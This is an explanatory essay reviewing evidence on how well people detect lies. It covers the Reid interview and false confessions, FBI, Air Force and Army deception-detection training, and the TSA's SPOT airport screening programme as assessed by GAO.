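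The judges were 37 firearms officers, 33 detectives and 37 undergraduates. Before each video they read a short summary of what the public knew at the time, and they skipped any case they recognised. Police officers averaged 72% accuracy and students 68%, both far above the usual 54%. More confident verdicts were more often right, unlike in most laboratory studies.

The 4-point difference between police and students was statistically significant, but small compared with the 14-point gap between the students and 54%. The officers' advantage came from the deceptive appeals. Detectives were better at identifying lies than truths, while the reverse was true of students. Some of the police advantage may therefore come from greater suspicion, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on honest appeals.

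Experience did not explain the advantage either. Detectives, who routinely question suspects, were no more accurate than firearms officers, who do not. Years of service had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.09). These results give little support to the idea that police work teaches people to recognise lies.

Individual scores ranged from 45% to 91%, but chance could explain most of this variation. Each person judged about 34 appeals on average, and with that many, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, compared with the 8.7 observed. Removing the chance variation as before leaves a standard deviation in ability of roughly 4 points, or somewhat more if some appeals were much easier than others.

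The majority verdict of the 107 judges was correct for 33 of the 36 appeals (92%). If each judge had had an independent 71% chance of being right about every appeal, the majority would almost never have been wrong. As in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, accuracy depended heavily on who was speaking.

The high scores are the best evidence that ordinary people can sometimes detect serious lies by watching. But they come from only 36 senders, and adding more judges would not make those senders more typical. Judges also learned from the summaries how the appealer was related to the victim, so they could use what they knew about such crimes as well as the appealer's behaviour. Every deceptive appealer had been convicted, so the sample left out people who lied on camera and got away with it, who may have been better liars.

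## Police officers taught to read suspects' behaviour

The most influential course in the United States for teaching police what to look for when detecting lies is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. Their manual, *Criminal Interrogation and Confessions*, first appeared in 1962 and is now in its fifth edition. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on false confessions, reports that hundreds of thousands of investigators have taken the training.

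John E. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches the Reid technique, describes its three phases in *Clarifying Misinformation about The Reid Technique* (2012). Investigators first analyse the facts of the case. They then hold a behaviour analysis interview, in which they accuse nobody. If they think the suspect is guilty, they begin a nine-step interrogation intended to produce a confession. A mistake in the interview can therefore lead them to interrogate an innocent person.

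### The behaviour analysis interview

*The Behavioral Analysis Interview* (Horvath, Blair and Buckley, 2008) describes the interview from the perspective of the company, which employs Joseph Buckley. The interviewer sits about five feet from the suspect, takes notes and stays neutral throughout, even when the suspect seems to lie. The interviewer spends the first few minutes on background questions to see how the suspect normally talks and moves, then asks investigative questions about the suspect's movements, access and motive.

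The interviewer also asks 15 to 20 "behaviour-provoking" questions, which innocent and guilty people supposedly answer differently. In the examples below, from Horvath and colleagues, an employee is suspected of stealing a $3,200 deposit from a department store.

| Question | Answer thought typical of the innocent | Answer thought typical of the guilty |
|---|---|---|
| What is this interview for? | The deposit is missing and he wants to prove he didn't steal it | Someone may have misplaced an envelope and he is there to help |
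| How do you feel about being interviewed? | He doesn't mind, and hopes it will help catch the thief | He has no feelings either way, but has to do it to keep his job |
| If the safe has a counter, why might it show one envelope too few? | It can't be his envelope, because he put it in | Perhaps the counter got stuck |

In theory, innocent people wonder who committed the crime and are willing to talk about it, while guilty people already know and have to watch what they say. Horvath and colleagues call this the "Sherlock Holmes Effect". They expect it only if the people involved care about the event, have had time to think about it, know something about the others who might have done it, and want the investigation to succeed.

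The account plausibly describes how many people behave, but the sample answers are not very reliable signs of guilt. An honest employee who knows he put the envelope in the safe has good reason to suspect whoever counted its contents.

Interviewers also note how quickly the suspect answers, along with eye contact, posture, gestures and movements of the feet and legs. According to *Training Law Enforcement Officers to Detect Deception* (Docan-Morgan, 2007), the manual lists looking away, covering the mouth while speaking and unnatural changes of posture as signs of lying. Reid instructors add that an investigator should look for changes from the suspect's normal behaviour and for several signs together, rather than rely on any single one. This is more careful than treating averted eyes as a lie, but an innocent person's behaviour may also change when the conversation moves from their job to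 a crime they are suspected of.

### The accuracy its proponents claim

The main evidence for the interview is a field study that Horvath, Brian Jayne and Buckley published in 1994. Four highly trained evaluators watched recordings of Reid employees interviewing real suspects in thefts from businesses. They correctly judged 86% of the innocent suspects and 83% of the guilty ones.

Those percentages leave out inconclusive verdicts, which made up 14% of verdicts on innocent suspects and 17% of those on guilty ones. Counting every verdict, the evaluators cleared about 74% of the innocent suspects and identified about 69% of the guilty ones. That would still be far better than the usual 54%.

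The researchers had difficulty establishing which suspects were guilty. They started with 87 suspects. For 36 of them, a confession or other independent evidence established guilt or innocence. For another 24, two experts estimated the probability of guilt, and the researchers accepted their judgement because both were at least 90% sure. The other 27 met neither standard, and they may well have been the hardest to judge.

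The experts based their estimates on five categories of information, including the suspect's behaviour and attitudes. So for those 24 people, the researchers were partly scoring one judgment of behaviour against another.

Relying on confessions raises the problem described earlier, that an interviewer who thinks a suspect is lying may press harder for one. Critics including Aldert Vrij have largely dismissed the field research because its ground truth is weak. Horvath and colleagues reply that other evidence or circumstances supported each confession, that the suspects were free to leave, and that the evaluators did equally well under both standards. They add that an occasional false confession would make the interview look less accurate than it is, by blurring the difference between innocent and guilty people.

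This last argument works only if false confessions are unrelated to how suspects behave. If an innocent man looks guilty, is interrogated because of it and confesses, the study would count him as guilty and mark the evaluators who thought he looked guilty as correct. The corroboration makes such cases less likely, but it does not help with the 24 suspects who never confessed.

Everyone the study tested was a suspect in a private investigation, and Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had formally studied how well the interview works for police. All four evaluators were also experts, so the study cannot show how much their training contributed to their scores.

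### What happened when researchers tested the training

Kassin and Fong tested the training on students in *I'm Innocent!* (1999). Sixteen participants each committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or did something similar but innocent. All had an incentive to deny the crime under interrogation. Forty observers then watched tapes of the interrogations and judged who was guilty. Some observers had first been trained with Reid materials, which, according to Docan-Morgan, consisted of 15 minutes of video and 10 minutes of reading.

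Observers in general could not tell true denials from false ones. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts.

The experiment's twenty-five minutes of training was too short to test a professional course fairly, and the tapes did not show a behaviour analysis interview. Horvath and colleagues point out that the interrogator rejected the suspects' denials and pounded his fist on the desk, whereas a Reid interviewer is supposed to stay neutral to avoid provoking misleading behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the behavioural signs it taught than about the full interview. It shows that a short lesson in those signs can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

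Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty*, examined whether training and experience change people's ability to tell lies from truth or their tendency to judge that suspects are lying. They compared 20 untrained students, 20 students given Kassin and Fong's training, and a group of police investigators. Each participant watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. The police had been told that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying.

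Training and experience made judges more likely to say that a suspect was lying but no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in threshold without an improvement in d′.

In 2006, Vrij, Samantha Mann and Ronald Fisher ran the first laboratory test of the interview's questions. Guilty participants took money from a wallet, while innocent ones played Connect Four in the room where the money went missing. A uniformed police officer then asked them 15 of the standard behaviour-provoking questions. On most of these questions, coders were more likely to score the innocent participants' answers as deceptive than the guilty participants' answers.

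Horvath and colleagues think this experiment has little bearing on real cases. A student in a laboratory has little reason to care who took the money, hardly knows the other people involved and has had no time to think about them, so the Sherlock Holmes effect might not appear. The objection is reasonable, but it also implies that the technique is limited, because many police suspects know nothing about the victim or the other suspects and have no wish to help the police.

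John E. Reid and Associates cites a more favourable study in *The Reid Technique International Research and the Value of Behavior Symptom Analysis*. Forty-eight people learned how innocent and guilty suspects are supposed to answer the questions, and then read the answers of one innocent and one guilty suspect from the same case. All but one (97.9%) picked out the innocent suspect. Untrained readers did worse, though better than chance. But all 48 people judged the same two suspects, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would work with others. Readers also knew that exactly one of the two was innocent, information that an investigator with a single suspect lacks.

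### How a wrong judgment can lead to a false confession

Once an investigator decides that a suspect is lying, he begins the Reid interrogation by firmly asserting the suspect's guilt. Kassin and colleagues describe the steps that follow. The investigator cuts off denials and presents incriminating evidence, which US law allows to be false. He may also express sympathy and suggest excuses that make the crime seem less shameful. Eventually he offers two versions of events, such as a cold-blooded killing or an accident, both of which involve admitting the crime.

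An interrogator who presumes guilt can make an innocent suspect behave in ways that look guilty. In a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, some participants committed a mock crime and others did not. The researchers led the interrogators to presume either guilt or innocence. Those who presumed guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. Their suspects sounded more defensive, and people who later heard recordings tended to judge them guilty, even when they were innocent.

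False evidence adds to the pressure to confess. In another experiment, Kassin and Katherine Kiechel wrongly accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. 48% signed a confession when nobody claimed to have seen them press it, compared with 94% when another person falsely claimed to have seen it. Pressing a key by accident is far less serious than murder, but real cases show that people also falsely confess to murder.

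One of them is Michael Crowe, who was 14 when his sister Stephanie was stabbed to death in her bed in California. Detectives questioned him repeatedly, confronted him with false evidence and used a voice stress analyser, a supposed lie detector that nobody has validated. Crowe came to believe he was the killer. "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it," he told them. He also implicated two friends. Prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found Stephanie's blood on the clothing of a local drifter.

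The misleading verdict in Crowe's case came partly from a machine, but in *U.S. v. Bickel*, a US military case, investigators relied on the suspect's behaviour. Kassin (2006), who testified at the trial as an expert witness, reports that five agents interrogated the man, who confessed to rape although there was no independent evidence against him. When asked why they had pressed him so hard, one agent cited his body language and his reactions to their questions. The lack of other evidence does not prove that the confession was false, so the case shows only how a judgment of demeanour can lead to a forceful interrogation.

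Investigators cannot count on recognising a false confession. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (2005), Kassin, Meissner and Norwick presented students and police investigators with confessions from ten prison inmates, half of which were false. The students were generally more accurate, but the police were more confident and more inclined to believe the confessions.

Nobody knows how often people confess falsely. Of more than 3,600 exonerations in a US registry, 13% involved people who had confessed, but that is a share of known wrongful convictions, not of all confessions. The company John E. Reid and Associates argues that false confessions are rare, and its *The Truth about the Research Social Psychologists Use* cites a survey of 182 police interrogations in which the researcher reported none. This is weak evidence that there were none, because such a survey would miss any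 false confession that nobody had exposed.

### The company's defence

John E. Reid and Associates replied to a draft of the 2025 review in a document also titled *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*. The company objects that liars in laboratory studies have little to lose and that the interviewers lack training. It says most experiments don't establish how a suspect normally behaves or allow for age, culture, mental illness or drugs. It adds that the people judging truthfulness see the interview in isolation, whereas an investigator may already know about the suspect's finances, movements and relationship with the victim.

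Hartwig and Bond found that lies are about equally detectable across settings, which weakens the complaint that the stakes in experiments are too low. The complaint that experiments lack context is stronger, because an investigator who knows what happened can notice a false statement that a student watching a tape would not recognize as false.

Buckley (2025), in *The Difference Between Research and Reality*, describes a suspect who denies visiting a murder victim's home on the day of the murder, although video shows him going in. Buckley says the false statement outweighs anything in the suspect's behaviour. This supports checking statements against facts, but it does not show that behaviour is informative. Buckley also agrees with the company's critics that no behaviour is unique to lying.

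The 1994 study offers some support for the company's view that watching a suspect adds to what the words reveal. With inconclusive verdicts again excluded, evaluators who read transcripts of the answers correctly judged 53% of guilty suspects and 80% of innocent ones, while those who saw and heard the answers correctly judged 76% and 88%. The doubts about ground truth also apply here. The innocent suspects also moved their hands and changed posture more than the guilty ones, which is hard to reconcile with treating changes of posture as a sign of guilt.

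John E. Reid and Associates blame false confessions on investigators who break the rules. They tell investigators not to threaten suspects, promise them leniency or deny them their rights, and to reconsider most interrogations after three or four hours. They also advise against lying about evidence to immature young people or to suspects who say they cannot remember the crime. By those standards, detectives should not have questioned Michael Crowe as they did.

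The company cites a study of the first 110 people exonerated by DNA evidence in the United States. The study found no case in which a cognitively normal person confessed falsely without coercive tactics such as threats, promises or extremely long interrogation. Long interrogations are common in known false confessions. In 47 proven cases with a recorded duration, suspects were held for an average of 16.3 hours, whereas investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts about 1.6 hours. Following the company's rules would probably prevent some false confessions, but it would not stop investigators from misjudging innocent people and interrogating them. The rules still allow investigators to treat demeanour as a reason for believing a suspect guilty.

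### A longer course at the FBI

Much longer training in different signs had better results. In *Positive Effects in Detecting Lies from Training to Recognize Behavioral Anomalies* (2012), Matsumoto, Hwang and colleagues studied 56 trainees at the FBI's National Academy in Quantico, Virginia. Most were senior American officers, with an average of almost 18 years' experience. The trainees took two courses at the same time over ten weeks, each with 22 two-hour classes. One covered the wording of statements, and the other covered faces, voices and gestures. Both taught signs that the researchers considered well supported by earlier studies.

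Before and after the courses, the officers watched ten short videos and judged whether the speaker in each was lying. The speaker lied in half of them. Five videos were about the theft of $50 in Frank and Ekman's experiment, and five were about the speaker's opinions on social issues. The table shows how often the officers were right.

| Videos | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 62% |
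| Lies | 48% | 63% |
| Truths | 55% | 61% |
| Thefts | 43% | 68% |
| Opinions | 60% | 54% |

The officers improved at judging both lies and truths, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their average scores for lies and truths correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.07 to 0.60, a substantial gain in the ability to tell the two apart. This amounts to about one more correct verdict in ten, however, and after about 88 hours of classes the officers still judged 39% of the truthful people to be lying.

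Officers improved only on the theft videos. The apparent drop on the opinion videos was not statistically reliable, but there was no sign that the skill transferred to them. Matsumoto and colleagues regard the theft result as encouraging because lies about crimes matter most to police. However, each officer saw only five theft videos before the course and five after it, so the result is based on very few of the people filmed.

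The researchers used different videos in the two tests and matched them for overall difficulty. One of the three classes took the tests in the opposite order, and all three improved by a similar amount overall, so it is unlikely that the second test was easier. But the researchers did not report the theft results separately for each class, so if the theft videos were easier in one test than in the other, that could still explain part of the 25-point jump.

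The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. Officers might have improved because they had taken the test before, tried harder the second time, or learned something elsewhere at the academy. In an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues, people who received bogus training did as well as people who received real training, perhaps because both groups paid closer attention. Matsumoto and colleagues checked whether officers had paid closer attention on the second test by comparing how long they spent on each, and found no reliable difference. But time spent is a poor measure of attention, especially in an online test that people could leave open. A comparison group at the academy that took the same tests without the courses would have been far more informative, but the researchers say the academy's schedule made this impossible.

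David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang also had a commercial interest in the subject. Both listed Humintell, a company that sells training in reading facial expressions, among their affiliations, and the course used its products. This does not make the result wrong, and they acknowledged that the study had no control group. But the study cannot show whether those products contributed anything, because the course taught everything together. The result is also unusually good. An earlier analysis that pooled 11 training experiments, most of them on much shorter courses, found an average gain of only 4 percentage points.

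### What police learn now

Police training in the United States varies across nearly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Kassin and colleagues report that recruits usually get brief instruction in interrogation at the academy and more specialised training when they become detectives. Their 2025 review still calls the Reid technique the most influential approach, but departments can now choose from several others. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions and advances in research on interviewing. Since the early 1990s, police in England and Wales have had a national programme based on gathering information, and several other countries have adopted versions of it.

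The Reid company now puts more emphasis on evidence than on behaviour. Buckley (2026), in *Another Erroneous, Inaccurate and Significantly Flawed Description of the Reid Technique*, maintains that the decision to interrogate depends mainly on whether the facts support or contradict the suspect's account. The company still teaches behaviour reading, however. In its 2025 guidance, it tells investigators to look for changes in a suspect's words, voice and body language, and to interpret them together with the case evidence.

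## A deception-detection course for US Air Force officers

Unlike the FBI study, the first of two experiments with serving US Air Force officers included an untrained group for comparison. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) reports on the five-year project, which the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded. The researchers came mainly from the University of Arizona, Florida State University, Michigan State University and the Air Force Institute of Technology.

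The researchers worried more about false information reaching commanders by email, chat or shared databases than about suspects in interview rooms. They describe a security test at the Air Force Institute of Technology in which many staff sent their login names and passwords to a supposed systems administrator who had asked for them by email. Software might flag suspicious messages, but the researchers thought people would still have to judge them, so they also developed a course.

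### The course and its software

The course consisted of three one-hour lectures. The first introduced deception and its detection, and the second taught specific cues, with examples in text, audio and video. The third covered mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge honesty, such as visual bias, the tendency to give more weight to what we see than to what we hear or read. In one of the project's experiments, observers watched, heard or read the same interviews about a mock theft. They judged 67% of the interviews truthful when only 53% were. The liars made a better impression on observers who could see them than on those who only heard or read their answers.

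The team also built Agent99 Trainer, a web-based version of the course. Students could watch a recorded lecture alongside its slides and transcript, jump between topics, and type in questions to find the relevant clip. They could also practise on examples, but had to think about each one for a set time, such as 20 seconds, before the software revealed whether the speaker had lied and which cues an expert had used. Crews, Cao and colleagues (2007), in *A Comparison of Instructor-Led vs. Web-based Training for Detecting Deception*, present teaching cues as a possible remedy for people's biases and shortcomings. This assumes that people detect lies poorly at least partly because they don't know what to look for.

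### The first experiment, with an untrained group

In autumn 2002, 125 officers at a large Air Force base took part in three sessions, one for each lecture. Three groups received about 45 minutes of training per session and a fourth received none. All three trained groups had live lectures in the first and third sessions. In the second session, one group had a lecture, one used Agent99 and one had some of each.

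All the officers took a knowledge test and a judgment test before and after each session. The knowledge test had 12 multiple-choice questions drawn from the lecture. The judgment test had six short interviews, three honest and three deceptive. Two were in text, two in audio and two in video. The second judgment test in each session used new interviews with different people.

The trained officers improved on the knowledge tests in all three sessions, while the untrained officers did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on the judgment tests. *Training Professionals to Detect Deception* (George, Biros and colleagues, 2003) reports the same two results.

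Knowledge was much easier to improve than judgment. The questions on the knowledge test were the same before and after the lecture, apart from their order, so officers knew what to listen for and had to remember it for less than an hour. To do better on the judgment test, they had to apply what they had learned to strangers, and even the better cues are only weak signs of lying.

The project's own research on cues supports the same conclusion. In the mock-theft experiment, highly motivated truth-tellers stumbled over their words more than highly motivated liars did. Burgoon and colleagues explained that they could not yet build software to combine different kinds of cue because "no set of deception cues has proven to be reliable enough" for most situations. That is also a good reason to expect little from a 45-minute lecture on cues.

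### How much a six-item test can show

Each answer on a six-item test is worth 17 percentage points. Someone who guesses has an 11% chance of getting at least five right, so only the group averages are informative, and even those are imprecise.

When untrained students tried out the tests, their scores had a standard deviation of one answer. If an officer's two scores in a session vary independently by that much, the change between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 answers, or 24 percentage points. If the four groups were equal in size, 31 officers were untrained and 94 were trained, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between their average improvements by about 5 points.

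On these assumptions, if training raised accuracy by about 14 points, a single session would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the benefit. If the true benefit were 4 points, the average in the earlier analysis of 11 training experiments, the chance would be about one in eight. The real chances were probably lower, because the researchers assigned whole classes of 16 officers to each group. There were only about eight classes, and officers in the same class may resemble one another. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a large improvement, but it provides very little evidence about a small one.

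Burgoon and colleagues call the lack of improvement their "most troubling finding". Accuracy rose in all groups in the first session and fell in the other two sessions. The researchers later discovered that the second judgment test in the session on cues was harder than intended. They had tried out the six versions of the test on 124 students and found no significant differences in difficulty. But only 12 to 16 students took each version, so they could easily have missed a 10-point gap between two versions.

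A harder test can explain why scores fell in that session. But trained and untrained officers took the same tests, so difficulty can explain why the trained officers did no better only if the test was so hard that everyone was close to guessing.

Two master's theses from the Air Force Institute of Technology, apparently on the same experiment, are somewhat more favourable to training. Lankowski (2003), in *Training Effects on Judgment Accuracy in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, found partial support for training improving detection and reducing false accusations. The support came from the first session and from the first two combined, while the second and third sessions gave contradictory results. However, the first session was the one in which all groups improved, including the untrained one. Lankowski also analysed lies caught and false accusations separately for each way of delivering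 the training, which made a favourable result by chance more likely.

Dziubinski (2003), in *Deception Detection in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, also found partial support for training. Her main finding was that officers were less accurate with audio and text than with richer media. This conflicts with Bond and DePaulo's review, in which judges did about equally well with a transcript, a soundtrack or a full recording. Each test used only two interviews per medium, so the difference may have come from the particular interviews rather than the medium.

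### The second experiment, without an untrained group

The researchers ran another study at the base in autumn 2003, with 177 officers. They dropped the lecture on mental shortcuts, recorded the other two on video so that everyone heard the same thing, and lengthened the judgment tests to ten items. The two sessions were five days apart. One group watched the video lectures, and four others used different versions of Agent99. The simplest version played the lecture straight through. The second added free navigation and a way to ask questions, the third added more examples, and the fourth added quizzes.

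Officers' average accuracy improved from the first test to the second in both sessions, and Burgoon and colleagues conclude that the training helped officers detect deception. But their control group, the officers who watched the video, also received training. Everyone might have improved because they had got used to the task or because the second test was easier. These explanations are plausible because untrained officers also improved in the first session of 2002. An untrained group in 2003 would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to the course.

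The comparisons between versions are more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned officers to each version. Over the whole course, officers who used Agent99 were more accurate than those who watched the video. In the first session, officers using versions with more features did better than those using the simplest one, and those using the version with quizzes did better than those using the same version without quizzes. In the session on cues, which dealt most directly with how to spot a lie, the version made no difference to accuracy.

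These results come from about two dozen planned comparisons of knowledge and accuracy, in each session and over the whole course. Four significantly favoured Agent99 or its fuller versions, when about one significant result would be expected by chance. Extra practice and quizzes may therefore have helped, though inconsistently. None of the comparisons shows how trained officers would have done against untrained ones.

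### Students who interviewed applicants

The most favourable evidence comes from an experiment at Florida State University. Students filled in a scholarship application, making themselves look as good as possible, and then had to defend their claims to another student, who questioned them for up to 20 minutes by email or over an internet voice link. Interviewers who had watched 20 minutes of the Air Force lecture on video a week earlier detected deception better than those who had not.

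This experiment did have an untrained group, and the benefit of training lasted a week. But every applicant had reason to embellish, so there was no honest group to show whether training also led to more false accusations. The trained interviewers may have caught more lies simply because they were more suspicious. Warning interviewers that about 40% of job applicants lie on their résumés did not improve detection, which counts against this explanation because a warning should also make people suspicious. But a warning had helped in an earlier version of the experiment.

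The task was also very difficult. In the earlier version, applicants told an average of 8.6 lies each, and the interviewers, who had not taken the course, detected only 8.1% of them. Even if training doubled that rate, most lies would go undetected. Unlike the officers, the interviewers could choose their own questions, so the lecture may have helped them ask better ones. Researchers have also studied questioning with military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School.

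### The favourable summary

In their executive summary, Burgoon and colleagues write that the course improved both knowledge of deception and "the ability to apply that knowledge in judgment tests". The summary omits that officers who took the course in 2002 were no more accurate than officers who did not. A later summary in the same document merges the two Air Force experiments. It reports the 2002 finding that trained officers knew more than untrained ones and the 2003 finding that users of the full Agent99 gained most in knowledge and judgment. A reader could easily conclude that trained officers had outperformed untrained ones in both knowledge and judgment.

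The researchers also report that in two pilot studies, detection accuracy improved by 63% among students who used Agent99 and by 46% among those who attended a lecture. They do not give the starting scores. If the Agent99 students began at the usual 54% and the 63% gain was proportional, they would have finished at 88%, far above the 73% of the best group in Bond and DePaulo's review. The pilots have the same weakness as the 2003 experiment because they compared two kinds of training and had no untrained group.

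In a test at the University of Arizona, students who used Agent99 improved, but did not do significantly better than those who attended a lecture. The Agent99 users tended to agree that the course had made them more confident in their ability to detect deception. In Kassin and Fong's experiment, training also raised confidence, although accuracy went down.

The 2002 experiment is the best test of the course because it compared trained and untrained officers on both honest and deceptive statements. The trained officers were no more accurate than the untrained ones. The more encouraging results come from studies with weaker designs.

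### The Army's training in nonverbal behaviour

The US Army Research Institute studied the subject through soldiers' experiences in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Curriculum Validation for Interpreting Nonverbal Behavior in Cross-Cultural Interactions* (Yager, Ruark and Metcalf, 2010) includes accounts from 39 soldiers of various ranks about reading the behaviour of local people. Some recalled that they or their interpreters had felt something "wasn't quite right" before an incident involving deception or a lethal threat. Some said it had taken them almost five months to become good at reading people from another culture.

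Soldiers had good reason to want such training, but their accounts are weak evidence that people can sense danger or lies. A soldier is likely to remember a bad feeling that came before an attack and forget one that came before an uneventful afternoon. To find out whether the feelings predicted attacks, researchers would need to know how often soldiers had them when nothing happened, and how often attacks came without them.

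The Institute and a company called eCrossCulture developed a course of six modules. The first was an introduction, and the others covered facial expressions of emotion, gestures from particular cultures, changes in behaviour, signs of imminent aggression, and credibility. The credibility module taught soldiers to check whether a person's expressions and gestures matched their story. Each module took about 30 minutes on a computer. David Matsumoto, who also led the FBI study, helped to design and assess the course.

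Yager and colleagues tested the course on Special Forces soldiers, military advisers and their trainers, and a mixed group of service members, veterans and social scientists. They randomly assigned people to a trained group or a control group. The analysis of each module's skills included 38 to 56 people. The control group took the same tests about an hour apart without any instruction. The table shows average scores on the skills tests.

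| Skill | Controls, before and after | Trained group, before and after | Significantly greater gain with training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising brief facial expressions (out of 14) | 8.6, 8.4 | 8.7, 10.1 | Yes |
| Recognising gestures (out of 10) | 3.7, 4.1 | 4.9, 8.5 | Yes |
| Noticing changes in behaviour | 4.8, 5.7 | 5.1, 5.6 | No |
| Recognising signs of aggression (18 images) | 11.5, 13.0 | 11.2, 13.3 | No |
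| Judging credibility | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.76, 1.00 | No |

The course succeeded most clearly at teaching gestures. A gesture has a fairly fixed meaning within a culture, so an officer who learns the gesture for "stop" can recognise it when someone else makes it. The test after training used the same ten gestures, performed by a different person. Lies have no equivalent sign, and an officer who recognises a flash of disgust on someone's face still doesn't know why the person feels it.

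Only the credibility module came close to measuring lie detection. Its test used videos of people telling a story twice, once truthfully and once falsely. The trained group improved slightly more than the controls, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Average scores were one or less, which suggests that there were very few stories to judge, so this test too could have missed a modest benefit.

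Knowledge about credibility rose much more. Trained participants gained 32.5 percentage points on that test, compared with 7.8 for the controls. One question was how reliably people around the world detect deception. The most common wrong answer was 74%, but the course taught that the figure is 53%, little better than chance. Learning this may have made participants more cautious about their hunches, but it did not make them better at detecting lies.

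Yager and colleagues suggest that three of the skills tests showed no benefit because the controls had learned from taking the first test an hour earlier. This fits the tests on changes in behaviour and aggression, where the controls improved about as much as the trained group, but not the credibility test, where the controls hardly improved. The researchers also point out that half an hour is very short, and that credibility alone could easily fill a course of 8 to 16 hours.

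## Airport officers trained to spot signs of deceit

The Army tested its course on a few dozen people at a time. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, employed thousands of officers to assess passengers' behaviour in a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on SPOT several times between 2010 and 2017.

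TSA began testing the method in 2003 at Boston's Logan airport, drawing partly on the security practices of the Israeli airline El Al. Between November 2006 and June 2007 it sent 644 behaviour detection officers to 42 airports. By March 2010 it had about 3,000 officers at 161 airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010). The programme later reached 176 airports and cost about $200 million a year. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) puts total spending since 2007 at about $900 million.

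### How officers scored passengers

Officers worked in pairs at the checkpoint, watching the queue and chatting briefly with some passengers. They had memorised a list of behaviours and features of appearance that TSA associated with stress, fear or deception, each worth a set number of points. The training covered 94 signs. Officers compared each passenger with what was normal at that checkpoint and added up the points in their heads. If both officers thought the total had passed a threshold, they sent the passenger for extra screening, even if they had noticed different signs.

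Extra screening took 13 minutes on average. It included a pat-down, a search of the passenger's belongings and a conversation that the passenger could decline. The officers looked for further signs as they talked. If the score passed a second threshold, or if they found something like a forged document, they called the police, who could question, detain or arrest the passenger.

New officers had four days of classes and three days of on-the-job training, then took a written test. TSA said an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. In its cost analyses, TSA assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but it collected no data on how many passengers officers actually assessed.

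### Deployment before validation

In its 2010 report, GAO found that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide without first establishing that officers could use the signs to identify dangerous passengers. The early trials had tested only whether airports could fit the method into their routines. In Providence, Rhode Island, police arrested two people with illegal drugs and one with a fraudulent passport, and TSA cited the trials as a success. But TSA did not compare the results with those of random searches, so it could not tell whether the officers had found more offenders than they would have by chance.

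TSA based some of the signs on Paul Ekman's research on emotion and used professional judgment to set the points. Ekman reviewed the scoring system and watched officers use it. He told GAO it was not clear that the signs and points could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research on the question. He also wanted to know how long officers could watch a crowd before tiredness made them less effective.

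TSA replied that it had needed to address threats other security measures might miss, and that nobody had rigorously validated any comparable large programme. In 2008 the National Research Council had found no scientific consensus that behavioural surveillance was ready for use against terrorism. Officials objected that the council had not considered recent unpublished government studies. Council officials answered that an agency should be cautious about relying on research that outside experts had not reviewed.

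TSA then increased the number of officers fivefold between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2010 without testing the method properly. An urgent threat may justify using an untested method for a while, but it is a weaker justification for such an expansion.

### What the referrals produced

About 2 billion passengers boarded flights at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008. The table shows what happened to the passengers officers picked out and gives GAO's later figures for 49 airports.

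| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for extra screening | about 152,000 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to police | about 14,100 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of extra screenings | 0.7% | 0.6% |

In the later period, officers sent about 167 passengers to extra screening for every arrest. TSA's database listed the reasons for arrest as fraudulent documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". TSA said that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but that it rarely, if ever, learned what those agencies found.

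In the earlier example, where one statement in twenty was a lie, only 6% of the average judge's accusations were right. Terrorists make up a far smaller share of airline passengers, so almost everyone officers picked out would be innocent, even if the officers were much better than the average judge.

Officers may also have missed dangerous people. Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not be Effective Says GAO* (2010) reports that GAO counted at least 16 people later linked to terror plots who had passed through US airports undetected. This is weak evidence that the method failed, because these people may not have been planning an attack on those trips. TSA also did not regularly station officers at every checkpoint, so officers may never have observed some of them.

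### The 2011 validation study

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to test SPOT against random selection. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports gave extra screening to 23,265 passengers they had selected with SPOT and 71,589 they were supposed to have selected at random. The contractor counted passengers as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if police arrested them. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

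GAO concluded in 2013 that the study could not show whether SPOT worked. One problem was that the scoring system made arrests more likely among passengers selected with SPOT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger needs four points for extra screening and six for a referral to police. Someone selected with SPOT already has at least four points and needs at most two more for a referral, while someone selected at random may need all six. Police will therefore see a larger share of the SPOT group and have more chances to arrest them, even if the two groups are equally likely to have committed an offence.

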